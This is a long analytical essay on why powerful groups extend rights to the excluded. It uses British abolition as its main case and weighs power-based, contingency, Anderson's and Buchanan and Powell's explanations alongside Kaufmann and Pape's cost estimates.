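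The model assumes that nobody can take the vote back once the rich have granted it. In France, the government introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and fell to a coup the next year. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, allow for such reversals, because democracy redistributes more and so may give the rich a reason to overthrow it. A right is therefore secure only while its holders, or someone else, can deter those who would remove it.

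### A worked example

The franchise model leaves out repression, but a simple example can include it. Suppose a ruling group gains 100 a year by excluding another group and spends 30 a year on keeping it down. Each year there is a 10% chance of a revolt that would cost the rulers 800, an expected loss of 80. Exclusion costs them 110 a year and brings in 100, so they concede. If the excluded group loses the power to revolt, the cost falls to 30 and the rulers never concede. The excluded group's suffering does not affect either result.

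The table adds two variations.

| Situation | Repression | Expected cost of revolt | Outside pressure | Total cost | Rulers' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of revolt | 30 | 80 | 0 | 110 | Concede |
| 5% chance of revolt | 30 | 40 | 0 | 70 | Keep exclusion |
| No power to revolt | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | Keep exclusion |
| No power to revolt, but a rival state imposes costs | 30 | 0 | 75 | 105 | Concede |

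The calculation can also include conscience. Suppose the chance of revolt is 5% and the rulers would give up 35 a year to stop feeling guilty. The total is now 105, so they concede, although neither the guilt nor the risk would have been enough alone. Douglass described British emancipation in much this way. Evidence of one motive, such as sincere reformers or frightened ministers, therefore does not rule out the other. Separating the two requires cases in which the victims posed no threat.

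Who applies the pressure also matters. People who can strike, vote or rebel can do it again if the rulers break their word. Pressure from a rival state lasts only while the rival finds it useful, and a gesture may be enough to relieve it. War reparations usually result from blunter outside pressure, since the victor demands them. Domestic factions have their own aims, so Southern industrialists could want segregation ended to attract investment and lose interest once it arrived. In *Brown* these pressures overlapped. The Soviet Union exploited American racism, while Black voters in northern cities had become important to Truman in the close election of 1948. The voters could be expected to keep asking for more after Soviet propagandists had moved on.

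### What counts as an interest

Critics can object that "interest" can be stretched to cover any outcome, since whites can be said to serve one interest when they resist equality and another when they grant it. The legal scholar Aziz Huq concludes that Bell did not count everything as an interest. But Bell's wording is loose. He allows that racial justice, "or its appearance", may itself be among the interests that policymakers value, and he requires only that a remedy "at least not harm" white interests. Johnson, in *Trying to Save the White Man's Soul*, goes further and proposes that whites have permanent spiritual and democratic interests in racial justice. That proposal may help win allies, but if saving one's soul counts as an interest, the power explanation no longer conflicts with the view that conscience moves the strong.

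The remedy is to list the relevant interests before looking at the case. The list should include money, safety, territory, votes and the support of allies, but not relief from guilt or the satisfaction of acting justly. There should also be evidence that the decision-makers had the interest in mind, since a historian can nearly always find some benefit afterwards.

Reputation is the hardest motive to classify as either self-interest or moral concern. Segregation damaged the reputation of the United States abroad because people in Fiji, India and Norway thought it was wrong. Many people in Asia and Africa had lived under white rule and so had their own reasons to object, but Norwegians had no such stake. A government that cares only about its image will behave better only if the people judging it care about more than image. The Cold War evidence therefore supports the view that Washington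 acted out of power and interest, but that explanation depends on moral concern elsewhere.

With the list fixed, the power explanation predicts that concessions will come when exclusion becomes more damaging to the strong, and stall or reverse when it becomes less so. Concessions will go no further than is needed to satisfy whoever is applying the pressure. Reform will often follow a fall in the profits of exclusion, as the historian Eric Williams argued about British slavery. The explanation also predicts that groups that can neither hurt the strong nor find an ally who can will get nothing of value.

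A concession would count against the view if it required a large sacrifice, went to a group that could not harm the strong, and was made without pressure from a third party. If it required little sacrifice, the strong might have made it for show. If the group could have caused trouble, they might have been trying to keep the peace, and if an outsider was pressing them, they might have been trying to win its goodwill. Voters who campaign for strangers and stand to gain nothing should not count as a third party, even though they put pressure on a government. They are part of the strong society, and the test is meant to detect their concern, whether it came from moral insight or from the empathy that Cofnas describes.

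Several exceptions would be very hard to explain by power alone if they occurred in different countries and the rulers knew in advance what they would lose. A single exception would prove little, because rulers sometimes misjudge how much trouble a group can cause.

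## The case that extension depended on accident and favourable conditions

Hundreds of thousands of British people signed petitions against the slave trade in the 1790s and 1800s. Most had nothing to gain from ending it, so the power explanation doesn't easily account for them. In *Moral Capital* (2006), the historian Christopher Leslie Brown accepts that the campaign's leaders were sincere, but he doesn't think Britain was bound to produce them. He asks why they organised in the late 1780s, even though their opinions were far older.

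### An old opinion

A long tradition in Roman and medieval legal thought held that slavery was contrary to nature and existed only by human convention. In the 16th century the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the Spanish Crown's right to enslave the peoples it had conquered in the Americas. Brown told the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours that before the 18th century people objected only to particular practices or the enslavement of particular victims, and nobody organised to end slavery everywhere. Even people who had been enslaved did not always turn against it. He mentions West African princes who had traded slaves, were seized by other traders and shipped to the Americas, and went back to selling people when they got home.

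Huemer's argument depends on the premise that people tend to abolish what they generally regard as seriously unjust. Brown thinks they usually don't. He walks past homeless people in New York in winter, thinks it shouldn't be that way, and goes to work. He also eats a lot of meat and considers his reasons indefensible. He expects future generations to assume that people like him didn't understand what they were doing, but says "we know exactly what we're doing". If people normally tolerate what they believe is wrong, centuries of inaction over slavery are unsurprising, and historians mainly need to explain why the antislavery movement arose.

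### How the American Revolution made it useful

The Society of Friends, or Quakers, a Protestant group with no priesthood to silence dissenters, was the first community to question slaveholding consistently. By the 1680s, some Quakers were arguing that slavery required violence, which their pacifism forbade. But many Quakers owned or traded slaves, and the Society did not make stopping a condition of membership until the 1760s and 1770s.

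Geography helped Quaker opponents of slavery in the northern American colonies. Slaves there were mostly 5–10% of the population and never more than 20%, so a Quaker in Pennsylvania could object to slavery without threatening the whole economy. In Barbados, where the economy depended on sugar and slavery, Quaker dissent failed. The two groups shared a faith, so the contrast suggests that moral objections had more effect where acting on them required less economic sacrifice. English Quakers praised the Americans' stand but refused to lobby Parliament about it.

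Brown thinks the quarrel over American taxes changed this. The colonists first claimed the rights of Britons, but those rights came with the sovereign Parliament they were resisting. They therefore appealed to natural rights that no parliament could remove. Anthony Benezet, a Quaker pamphleteer in Philadelphia, asked why slaves did not have these rights too. British writers called the colonists hypocrites, and the colonists answered that British ships had brought the slaves.

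Neither side was proposing to free anyone. But by blaming each other for slavery, they made people see it as a moral wrong rather than a fact of life, so that opposing it did a person credit. After losing the war, the British elite spent a few years questioning what was wrong with their empire, and reformers found that they could use opposition to slavery to advance other aims. Wyman-McCarthy's *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* summarises this part of the book as saying that Evangelicals wanted to make piety fashionable and Quakers wanted to strengthen their identity as a denomination.

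Thomas Clarkson, who did more than anyone to build the national campaign, was about 24 and hoped it would make his name. Brown says in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that every abolitionist except perhaps Benezet had some other purpose that mattered at least as much to them. He doesn't think this made them insincere, but it makes their motives hard to classify as selfish or selfless. The US government's concern for its reputation during the Cold War is similarly hard to classify.

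Brown's estimate of how unlikely all this was varies. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the 19th century were "very unlikely" given the world of the 18th. Elsewhere he denies that today's consensus against slavery was inevitable, but adds that he isn't calling it unlikely or highly contingent. He is most consistent in saying that the hard step was starting a movement at all. Once it existed, campaigners could lobby for nearly 50 years and wait for a friendly government. They got one in 1806 after William Pitt died, and another Parliament they could work with after the electoral reform of 1832, though neither change had much to do with slavery. Brown thinks Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, but a different one, even if smallpox had killed Clarkson at six.

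### MacAskill's inference and its critics

The philosopher William MacAskill concludes in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that abolition depended on unusual people making unusual choices, and that without them slavery might have survived. Slavery was common through most of history, and enslaved people often resisted it, yet earlier slave societies had no successful abolitionist campaign. British slavery was not already in decline either. Wyman-McCarthy reports that research in the 1970s disproved Eric Williams's claim that West Indian profits were falling. In remarks that *Reclaiming Moral Capital* quotes, MacAskill is more cautious and calls abolition "at least arguably" contingent to a significant degree.

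Wyman-McCarthy points out that Brown emphasises the contingency of the moment, whereas MacAskill emphasises the contingency of activists' choices. The difference matters for anyone who hopes to imitate the abolitionists. MacAskill's hero is Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who saw slavery in Barbados and later harassed slave-owning Quakers with a sort of guerrilla theatre. He did this decades before the London society of 1787, and most people thought him a crank. His life is good evidence that a courageous activist can prepare the ground for a movement but may not start one if the time is wrong.

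Schliesser (2022), one of the harshest reviewers, complains in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* that MacAskill never mentions Toussaint Louverture or Jean-Jacques Dessalines, who led the revolution in Haiti, or Abraham Lincoln. Schliesser also doesn't recall any mention of the American Civil War. MacAskill sets resistance aside because he follows Brown in thinking that slaves' resistance needs no explanation and that the puzzle is why people who benefited from slavery attacked it.

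MacAskill can fairly leave the rebels out when explaining the British campaign, but not when explaining the end of slavery. Resistance was common, but its results varied. In Saint-Domingue the rebels destroyed the richest slave colony in the Americas, and in Jamaica the rising of 1831–2 helped to bring emancipation forward. As Wyman-McCarthy notes, MacAskill does distinguish the movement from abolition, but his conclusion that slavery might have survived is about abolition, so he has to account for the rebellions. Schliesser also cites work on the many cultures that did without slavery. If there were many, Britain's turn against slavery was less of a departure from the human norm than MacAskill supposes.

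*What We Owe the Past* adds that MacAskill leaves out that Lay wanted to end slavery as part of a wider rejection of the values of the marketplace. It also accuses MacAskill of using the historian Robin Blackburn's work against Williams, although Blackburn considers his own findings consistent with a strong version of Williams's thesis. But Williams made two claims, that slavery helped to finance British industry and that industrialists then got rid of slavery, and a historian can accept the first without the second, as Brown more or less does.

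### Anderson on power and bias

Brown regrets not emphasizing more that the abolitionists hardly ever asked enslaved people what they wanted. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks this sort of omission is the main reason moral reasoning goes wrong.

Anderson (2015) treats moral principles as tools for settling conflicts. People with power over others tend to interpret the principles in their own favour, and thinking harder may not help, because the bias is already in what they think about. Her evidence is the American debate over slavery. White abolitionists relied on the Golden Rule, that you should treat others as you would want to be treated, and had little success with it. Slaveholders could accept the rule but dispute what followed from it. For example, a slaveholder who believed that Africans needed masters might say that in their place he would want a kind master.

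This is a problem for Huemer, who expects reformers to win partly because they tend to hold influential positions. If Anderson is right, people in those positions find it hardest to see what they are doing to others. She proposes that the excluded organise and contest the rules themselves, so that the powerful have to answer them as people with claims. She also wants societies to run "experiments in living", trying out new arrangements and learning from the results.

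In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) argues that freed people's disputes over the terms of their work helped to settle what free labour meant after slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. British apprenticeship illustrates what happens without their influence, since the Parliament that designed it included no freed people.

Anderson's approach also offers a partial answer to Leffler, who complained that we have no way to check a moral intuition. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging a moral change by how it came about. If people changed their minds through a process that reduces bias, that is some reason to think they improved, and it doesn't require first assuming that the new view is correct. People may still disagree about which processes reduce bias.

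Her account and the power explanation both imply that little will happen until the weak organise, but they differ over what organising does. If it only makes exclusion harder to maintain, as the power explanation holds, the strong should take back their concessions when the pressure stops. Some of those concessions should last if organising corrects a bias, as she argues.

Growing concern for animals shows that moral gains don't always require a challenge from the excluded. The philosophers Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, find this concern especially encouraging because the push came from outside the oppressed group. But factory farming persists, which is about what Anderson should expect for a group that has sympathisers but can't challenge its own treatment.

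### Security, prosperity and threat

Buchanan and Powell are more interested in what sort of society will listen to a movement than in who starts one. They begin with water fleas. Some species grow helmets and spines only if they detect chemical traces of predators during development, because armour slows them down and uses energy. Buchanan and Powell think that exclusive morality, which keeps concern within one's own group, develops in a similar way, and they treat the response as largely a matter of degree. People who grow up among signs that outsiders are dangerous (violence, infectious disease, competition for scarce resources) tend to restrict their concern. Without those signs they can become more inclusive, though nothing guarantees that they will.

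On this account, inclusive morality is a luxury good, likely to be widespread and stable only where people have escaped the harsh conditions in which early humans often lived. Britain in the late 18th century was richer and safer than ever before. It also had high literacy, free expression and a government that responded to public opinion. Abolitionists exploited these conditions by supplying clergymen with ready-made antislavery sermons and sending artists onto slave ships under false pretences to draw what they saw.

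Some of the supporting evidence comes from experiments by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, in which one person divides money with a stranger, who can refuse the offer and leave both with nothing. People from societies with developed markets were much more likely to treat the stranger fairly. Economic downturns are also associated with more racist and xenophobic behaviour, and epidemics with harsher treatment of immigrants. These findings fit the theory, but sharing money one has just been given is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a plantation.

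Brown rejects any link between wealth and moral concern. He told 80,000 Hours that the wealthiest nations of 18th-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery, and that Britain, France and Germany were very rich while they ruled Africa by force. These examples are consistent with Buchanan and Powell's claim, which is only that good conditions are necessary. But they limit what the claim can explain, because the same prosperous decades produced both the abolitionists and an explosion in the slave trade.

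The dates of the British campaign are a better test. The conservative backlash against the French Revolution halted the campaign in the 1790s, which fits the idea that fear narrows concern. But Parliament outlawed the slave trade in 1807, during the war with Napoleon. Buchanan and Powell could reply that the naval victory at Trafalgar in 1805 had made invasion unlikely, though they would have to show that members of Parliament felt safer and voted differently because of it.

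The theory is most useful for explaining how moral circles shrink. Buchanan and Powell argue that a perceived threat can shrink them even if it is not real, so leaders who gain from hatred can manufacture one. A Nazi government manual told schoolteachers to teach the Golden Rule but to make clear that it applied only to racial comrades. Propagandists before the Rwandan genocide called Tutsis cockroaches, which suggested both disease and something less than human. Buchanan and Powell take this as a sign that the public still granted the victims some moral worth, since otherwise nobody would have needed to dehumanise them.

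If moral progress were learning of the kind Smyth described, it should survive hard times. Buchanan and Powell's theory gives little reason to count on that. They describe the recent trend toward inclusion as "not inevitable or perhaps even probable".

### A single observation

According to Brown, no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. After Napoleon's defeat, the British used diplomacy and their navy against other countries' slave trades. Brown doubts that France, Portugal or the Netherlands would have had movements against their own trades without that pressure. If Brown is right, the worldwide ban on slavery counts as little more than one independent observation, which is the most extreme form of Hopster's objection to Huemer.

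British pressure on other countries makes it just as hard to infer that abolition was a fluke. Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours interview, suggested that independent movements on related issues would be a sign of a common cause, and that their absence would be a sign of luck. But once Britain was pressing other countries, nobody could find out what they would have done alone.

An invented example shows how little one case can settle. Suppose that five countries each have the same chance of starting a movement in any decade, and that the first to do so ends the experiment, because the others copy it or give in to it. Compare a chance of 2% with a chance of 20%. If conditions were ripe from 1750, three decades passed with no movement and one began in the fourth. The probability of that is

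- at 2%: (0.98⁵)³ × (1 − 0.98⁵) ≈ 7.1%
- at 20%: (0.8⁵)³ × (1 − 0.8⁵) ≈ 2.4%

so the record favours the lower chance by three to one. If conditions were ripe only from 1780, the movement came in the first decade. The probabilities are then 9.6% and 67%, and the record favours the *higher* chance by seven to one. Everything depends on when the clock starts, which is much of what the historians disagree about. Brown could accept the later date and still call abolition contingent, because on his account the conditions came from a colonial war that might have gone otherwise.

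A few cases were at least partly independent. Haitians ended slavery by revolution before Britain banned the slave trade, but they were freeing themselves, so their success is not evidence that the strong come to care for the weak. Brown thinks Massachusetts might have outlawed slaveholding without the American Revolution. He also describes Islamic revivals in West Africa that tried to stop the sale of Muslims to Christian traders, which were a kind of local antislavery movement but sought to protect only fellow Muslims.

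Historians broadly agree that abolition was not inevitable, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of them prefer contingency and human agency to the idea that history has a direction, according to the publisher's description of Yerxa's collection *British Abolitionism and the Question of Moral Progress in History* (2012), so they might well say the same of other events. Brown himself grants that the question "can't be proved or disproved".

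The modest version of the contingency explanation is much easier to defend. On this version, accident affected when slavery ended, even if it would have ended eventually anyway. Brown thinks slavery could have lasted well into the 20th century. A convergence theorist can treat that as a longer delay before the same outcome, but several more generations would have been born into slavery.

### What has to be present

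| Account | What extension requires | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Brown | A political dispute that makes an old moral opinion useful, and people ready to organise around it | Movements that begin in several countries without any such dispute |
| MacAskill | Committed activists at a time when values are unsettled | The same reforms arriving on their own where there were no such activists |
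| Anderson | Organised challenge by the excluded | Costly, lasting reform for people who had no part in winning it |
| Buchanan and Powell | Security and prosperity that people can feel, with literacy and open debate | Concern that spreads, and lasts, among people who are poor or afraid |

A single society could meet all of these conditions at once, and Britain in the early 1830s came fairly close. The accounts differ about groups that cannot organise. On Anderson's account, these groups have little hope of protection until they find a way to be heard. On Buchanan and Powell's, a rich and confident society might protect them anyway, but might stop the next time it felt threatened.

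## Did ending slavery cost Britain more than it gained?

British abolition is the strongest case for the convergence argument. Britain gave up its profitable slave trade in 1807, then spent sixty years trying to make other countries do the same. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that it cost an average of 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that about 5,000 British people died in the effort. By comparison, rich countries' foreign aid averaged 0.23% of national income between 1975 and 1996, excluding aid that recipients had to spend in the donor country.

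Kaufmann and Pape count a policy as costly moral action only if its supporters justify it on moral grounds, it leaves the state's own citizens worse off on balance, and the supporters bear some of the loss. The last condition excludes cases where a small group acts on its principles entirely at other people's expense. Most British abolitionists meet it because they were middle-class townspeople who paid taxes and bought sugar like their neighbours.

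### What the 1.8% includes

| Source of loss | Percentage of national income (yearly average) | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression, including diplomatic, legal and naval costs | 0.05 | Government spending |
| Compensation to planters | 0.09 | Government spending |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 | Forgone revenue |
| Slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55 | Forgone trade |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17 | Forgone trade |
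| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 | Forgone trade |
| Sugar-carrying trade | 0.23 | Forgone trade |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 | Higher prices |
| **Total as printed** | **1.78** | |
| **Actual sum of the rows** | **1.95** | |

The printed total is 0.17 less than the sum of the rows, which is exactly the figure for reduced exports to West Africa. Kaufmann and Pape don't explain the gap. They may have left that row out because the slave-trade row already includes goods for slave traders, but this is a guess. The error, if it is one, matters much less than the fact that the table mixes different kinds of costs.

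The government spent only the first two amounts, which together come to 0.14% of national income a year. Over sixty years, that adds up to about one month's national income, while the printed total adds up to nearly thirteen months'. Campaigners for a naval memorial in Portsmouth have nonetheless cited 2% of national income as the cost of the Royal Navy's West Africa Squadron alone. The historian Alan Lester points out that the squadron's costs are all in the 0.05% row.

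Even the compensation was not entirely a loss to Britain. It came to about 5% of a year's national income, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). Spread over sixty years, that is close to the 0.09% in the table. But Kaufmann and Pape note that most planters were absentee landlords living in England. Much of the money therefore went from British taxpayers to British landowners. This was a sacrifice for the taxpayers, but it left the country as a whole no poorer.

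Most of the estimate is income that Britons would have earned if they had gone on trading in slaves and supplying the colonies that bought them. This lost income is a real cost. In the 35 years after 1807, British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly 25%, while production in competing slave economies rose by more than 210%. The size of the loss is harder to establish, because it depends on how much merchants earned by moving their ships and money into other business.

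The deaths are easier to count. Kaufmann and Pape count deaths among soldiers in West African garrisons, members of inland expeditions and officials in Sierra Leone. In a webinar for History Reclaimed, a group that defends Britain's imperial record, the historian Andrew Lambert puts casualties in the navy alone at more than 2,000, nearly all from tropical disease.

### Losses against gains

The historian David Eltis calculated that Britain spent almost as much on suppressing the slave trade between 1816 and 1862 as it had made in profits from it over the same number of years before 1807. Lester complains that admirers of the squadron leave out Eltis's opening words, "In absolute terms". Britain's economy had grown between the two periods, so the profits had been a larger share of national income than the spending was. The comparison also covers only 46 of the roughly 200 years in which British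 traders made money from slaves, and it leaves out what planters earned from the slaves' work.

Britain therefore did not spend more on ending slavery than it had earned from it. The cost looks far larger when forgone trade is included, but those losses are profits from slavery that Britain no longer made. They are good evidence of sacrifice but don't show that Britain repaid what it had taken, and none of the money went to the people it had enslaved.

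History Reclaimed argues that Britain renounced "huge potential profits" in 1807, but elsewhere it cites Eltis's *Atlantic Cataclysm* (2025) for the view that slavery had only a limited effect on the British economy. Both claims could be true, since a trade can enrich merchants without transforming a country's economy. But the less slavery contributed to Britain, the less Britain as a whole gave up by ending it.

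### Was slavery already failing?

Giving up the slave trade would have been much less of a sacrifice if slavery had already been in decline. Eric Williams, a historian and later prime minister of Trinidad, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that it was. In his account, as summarised in *History of Africa* (Shillington, 2019), the British Caribbean was in serious decline by the last quarter of the 18th century, partly because it had lost markets in the American War of Independence. Meanwhile, Britain was becoming an industrial economy that needed free workers.

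Seymour Drescher answered in 1977 with *Econocide*. Leon Ablan (2024) explains that the title refers to the economic damage abolitionists did to Britain. Kaufmann and Pape cite figures from Drescher and others that are hard to reconcile with decline. Sugar production reached a record 310,000 tons in 1805. British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar and British ships carried 52% of the slaves crossing the Atlantic, and both shares were rising. The West Indies accounted for 21% of Britain's overseas trade in 1803–07, their highest share ever.

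The British West Indies did decline later, but Kaufmann and Pape attribute this largely to abolition itself, which stopped planters from buying new captives while their rivals continued to do so. Slaves also remained valuable to their owners. *Capital and Coercion* (Martins 2026) finds from tax censuses that households in the Cape Colony accumulated slaves for decades after 1807, mainly for their value as capital.

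Other historians looked for a less direct economic cause. David Brion Davis thought that industrialists found slavery disturbing but were comfortable with wage labour, and that attacking slavery helped make wage labour respectable. Thomas Haskell argued that long-distance commerce taught people to think about the distant effects of their actions. Stamatov (2014), in *Beyond and against capitalism*, raises good objections to both. French and Catalan businessmen sided with slavery, although they should have had the same interests as British ones. And by Haskell's reasoning, British slave traders should have been the first to develop a conscience, since they ran some of the most sophisticated long-distance businesses of their time, but none of them joined the abolitionists.

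Some of Williams's case survives, including his separate claim that slavery helped to finance British industry. In *Benefitting from brutality?*, Rönnbäck, Daudin and colleagues (2026) call the profitability of the trade one of the most contentious issues in economic history. Economic interest also played some part in abolition. Leon Ablan cites a 2023 study by Figueroa and Fouka, who found that changed values and the economic interests of people who owned no slaves both contributed.

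But Williams was wrong about the timing, which matters most here because the power explanation predicts that reform will often follow a fall in the profits of exclusion. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807, when profits were high.

### The campaign at sea

*The Long Campaign* (2025), by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, uses newly assembled archival data to study the Royal Navy's patrols against the slave trade. According to Marginal Revolution's account of the paper, the patrols peaked in the late 1840s and early 1850s, when they occupied over 14% of the fleet. They captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but reduced the trade only modestly at best. Slavers took an estimated 3.2 million people from West Africa between 1808 and 1863, according to The Conversation's *Royal Navy sailors were appalled by conditions on slave ships*, so the navy freed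 about one in twenty of them.

Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the Atlantic slave trade. This seems to contradict the point above, but they include what Britain did to other governments. By mid-century, nearly 80% of transatlantic slave voyages sailed under Brazilian or Portuguese flags. In 1845 Parliament authorised the navy to seize Brazilian slave ships, and in 1850 British warships entered Brazil's harbours and burned them. Brazil then imposed an effective ban on the trade. Threatening a government that let its planters buy the captives achieved much more than catching ships on the open sea.

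Britain was careful about whom it threatened. It searched Portuguese ships without permission from 1839 and fought a short undeclared war with Brazil. But when the United States objected in 1841 to British officers boarding ships under the American flag, Britain backed down, and in 1858 it withdrew from Cuban waters after another American protest. Ministers seem to have pursued a moral aim as far as British power safely allowed, though they still ran some risks. French anger over searches helped keep relations with France poor in the 1840s, and there was a war scare with the United States.

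The patrols also shrank when the navy had other work. Eltis, whom Lester quotes, found sharp drops during the first Opium War and the Crimean War. Even then, the navy kept some ships off West Africa, and Parliament repeatedly refused to abandon the campaign. In 1850 members defeated a motion to withdraw the squadron, although they had decades of evidence that the patrols were expensive and weren't working well.

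Gwee and Tan examined the votes on ending the patrols and found that ideology was the main factor in members' support. This is some of the best evidence for the convergence argument, because Britain gained nothing directly from the patrols and members almost certainly knew the cost. Their ideology may have included some national pride. Kaufmann and Pape report that arguments about prestige helped to defeat the 1850 motion, since by then the world associated Britain with the cause.

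Most of the 150,000 people the navy rescued gained only limited freedom. They first had to survive the voyage to a court that could release them, which could take months and killed people at about the same rate as the Atlantic crossing. Under the Act of 1807, officials were then to enlist them or apprentice them for up to 14 years. According to Lester, the authorities forced at least 8,000 into the army or navy, and assigned at least 75,000 in Sierra Leone to masters as labourers and servants. They later shipped some 15,000 to the West Indies, where emancipation had left planters short of workers. A few did well, including Samuel Ajayi Crowther, who became the first Anglican bishop of West Africa.

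### Why people were willing to pay

Kaufmann and Pape don't think Britons made this sacrifice out of concern for all humanity. By the mid-18th century most Britons already thought slavery violated everyone's right to liberty, but they did nothing about it. The people who eventually acted were mainly Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists) and evangelicals inside the Church.

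Dissenters were barred from the universities and many public offices, and had to marry in Anglican churches. They thought the Church, the aristocracy and the slave owners supported one another. Planters harassed Dissenting missionaries, Anglican clergy in the colonies took the planters' side, and the Church itself owned two slave plantations in Barbados. Dissenters therefore saw attacking slavery as part of reforming a corrupt society at home.

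Many abolitionists also believed that God punished nations. In 1783 Quakers asked, in the pamphlet that began the mass campaign, whether "this great iniquity will go unpunished", and many people took the loss of America that year as a sign that it would not. In 1807 James Stephen explained the calamities of the war with France the same way. An estimate of lost exports would not have swayed people who believed this.

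Abolitionists expected God to punish slavery because they thought it was wrong, so even their fear of punishment, which looks self-interested, depended on a moral judgement. A convergence theorist can accept that. It is more of a problem for Huemer that the judgement finally gained its force from a theology that many realists would call false.

The abolitionists' concern for Africans also had limits. They wanted to turn people they regarded as ignorant savages into pious Christians and docile workers, and few knew or respected anything about African societies. Kaufmann and Pape call this cultural imperialism. The abolitionists still included Africans in their moral circle, as people whose souls mattered, but gave them little say in what would be good for them.

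### Why politicians went along

Before 1807, William Wilberforce could usually count on only about thirty committed "Saints" in the House of Commons, and the slave interest had about as many firm supporters. The Saints won by allying with politicians who cared less about slavery than about their own position. Kaufmann and Pape call this a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, each side votes for what the other wants, but the Saints agreed on nothing except slavery, so they had no votes to trade. They could only offer politicians credit for supporting a popular cause.

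Governments had good reason to want credit for abolition. Around 390,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade in 1791–2, more than had elected the Parliament they were petitioning. Conservative governments were refusing electoral reform and suppressing radicals, and abolition was a concession that would mostly hurt people overseas. This is close to Acemoglu and Robinson's account of why elites make reforms, except that people were demanding something for others.

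In 1806 the British government presented a ban on supplying slaves to captured French colonies as a way to avoid strengthening colonies that France might get back. A peer accused the prime minister, Lord Grenville, of disguising abolition as national interest, the reverse of the usual suspicion that moral language hides self-interest. Grenville replied that if so he would be glad, "not of the disguise, but of the abolition".

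After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters had more direct power. They made up an estimated 21% of voters, and in the elections from 1835 to 1857 the two main parties were only 4 to 16 percentage points apart. Even a minister who cared nothing about Africans had good reason not to offend Dissenters. Lester concludes that Kaufmann and Pape found only "the humanitarianism of self-interest". That phrase describes many of the politicians, but Lester is wrong to apply it to the abolitionists, for whom Kaufmann and Pape give a different explanation.

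High duties on foreign, slave-grown sugar were the most expensive test of Britain's commitment to abolition. They kept that sugar out, and from 1835 to 1846 they cost British consumers £5 million to £5.5 million a year. Every four years, consumers paid about as much extra as the planters' entire compensation. When a Whig government tried to lower the duties in 1841, most abolitionists chose expensive sugar over free trade, 33 Whig members deserted the government, and it fell.

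In 1846 Parliament equalised the duties anyway. Sugar production in Brazil and Cuba grew, and slave exports from West Africa rose to more than 78,000 people a year, close to the peak of the 1780s. Britain was now buying more slave-grown sugar while sending more warships to stop the slave trade that supplied the growers. Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, thinks politicians offered the warships as compensation for the sugar purchases. Most abolitionists never asked for a similar duty on slave-grown cotton from the American South, which Britain's largest export industry needed. Lord Clarendon admitted in 1846 that Britain was indebted to slave labour "for our very position in the world as a nation".

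Consumers could oppose the duties without being callous. Only one adult man in seven could vote after 1832, so many of the people paying extra for sugar had never had a say. Some free traders also saw themselves as opponents of slavery and expected free labour to outcompete slave labour in an open market. *Free-Trade Ideology and Transatlantic Abolitionism* (Palen, 2015) finds that free-trade ideas influenced American abolitionists too. Still, the public's willingness to pay extra for sugar lasted eleven years after 1835, and Parliament never tested whether people would pay extra for cotton.

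### Haiti and Jamaica

In Saint-Domingue, enslaved people freed themselves, defeated the army that Napoleon sent to restore slavery, and founded Haiti in 1804. Their revolution's effect on Britain is hard to judge. Blackburn says that the revolt, together with panic about French radicalism, doomed all reform for a time. After 1804 Haiti was in effect Britain's ally against France, and sympathy for it grew. When news leaked in 1814 that the victorious powers meant to return Haiti to France, an outcry in Britain led the government to drop the idea.

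History Reclaimed observes that the number of Africans shipped across the Atlantic kept rising after 1791, and so did their price. Buyers should have lost interest if the revolution had made slavery look too dangerous to continue, so this is good evidence that fear of revolt did not ruin the slave trade. That fear could still have affected politicians, who had to pay for garrisons and answer for massacres, whereas planters mainly wanted that year's crop.

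The Jamaican revolt of 1831 shows how revolt and conscience could work together. Planter-led militias killed hundreds of Black people, burned Methodist and Baptist churches, and tried to court-martial two missionaries. This gave British Dissenters their own grievance against the planters, just before an election in which many of them could vote for the first time. Thomas Fowell Buxton appealed to both fear and faith when he told the Commons that without abolition there would be civil war in the colonies, and that Heaven would favour the slaves.

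In May 1833 abolitionists delivered 5,020 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters in Britain. The revolt had helped create this pressure, but enslaved people had revolted before without winning emancipation. This time, many more people in Britain were prepared to take their side. Historians still weigh the causes differently. In History Today's *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?* (2026), James Walvin cites economic factors and Gelien Matthews emphasises the revolutionary conduct of the enslaved.

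### Paying the owners

The £20 million that Parliament granted to slave owners in 1833 came to about £25 for each person freed. Marginal Revolution defends the payment as the only practical and peaceful way to end slavery, and recalls that Wilberforce thanked God on his deathbed that England was willing to pay it. Peaceful emancipation was better than a war, but most abolitionists opposed compensation, and the planters were not strong enough to insist on it, since by 1833 they had between 12 and 19 reliable supporters in the Commons.

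Kaufmann and Pape offer a better explanation. Parliament still consisted largely of upper-class men who didn't want to set a precedent against any kind of private property. They were protecting their own estates, which fits the power explanation, although they probably also believed that taking property without payment was unjust.

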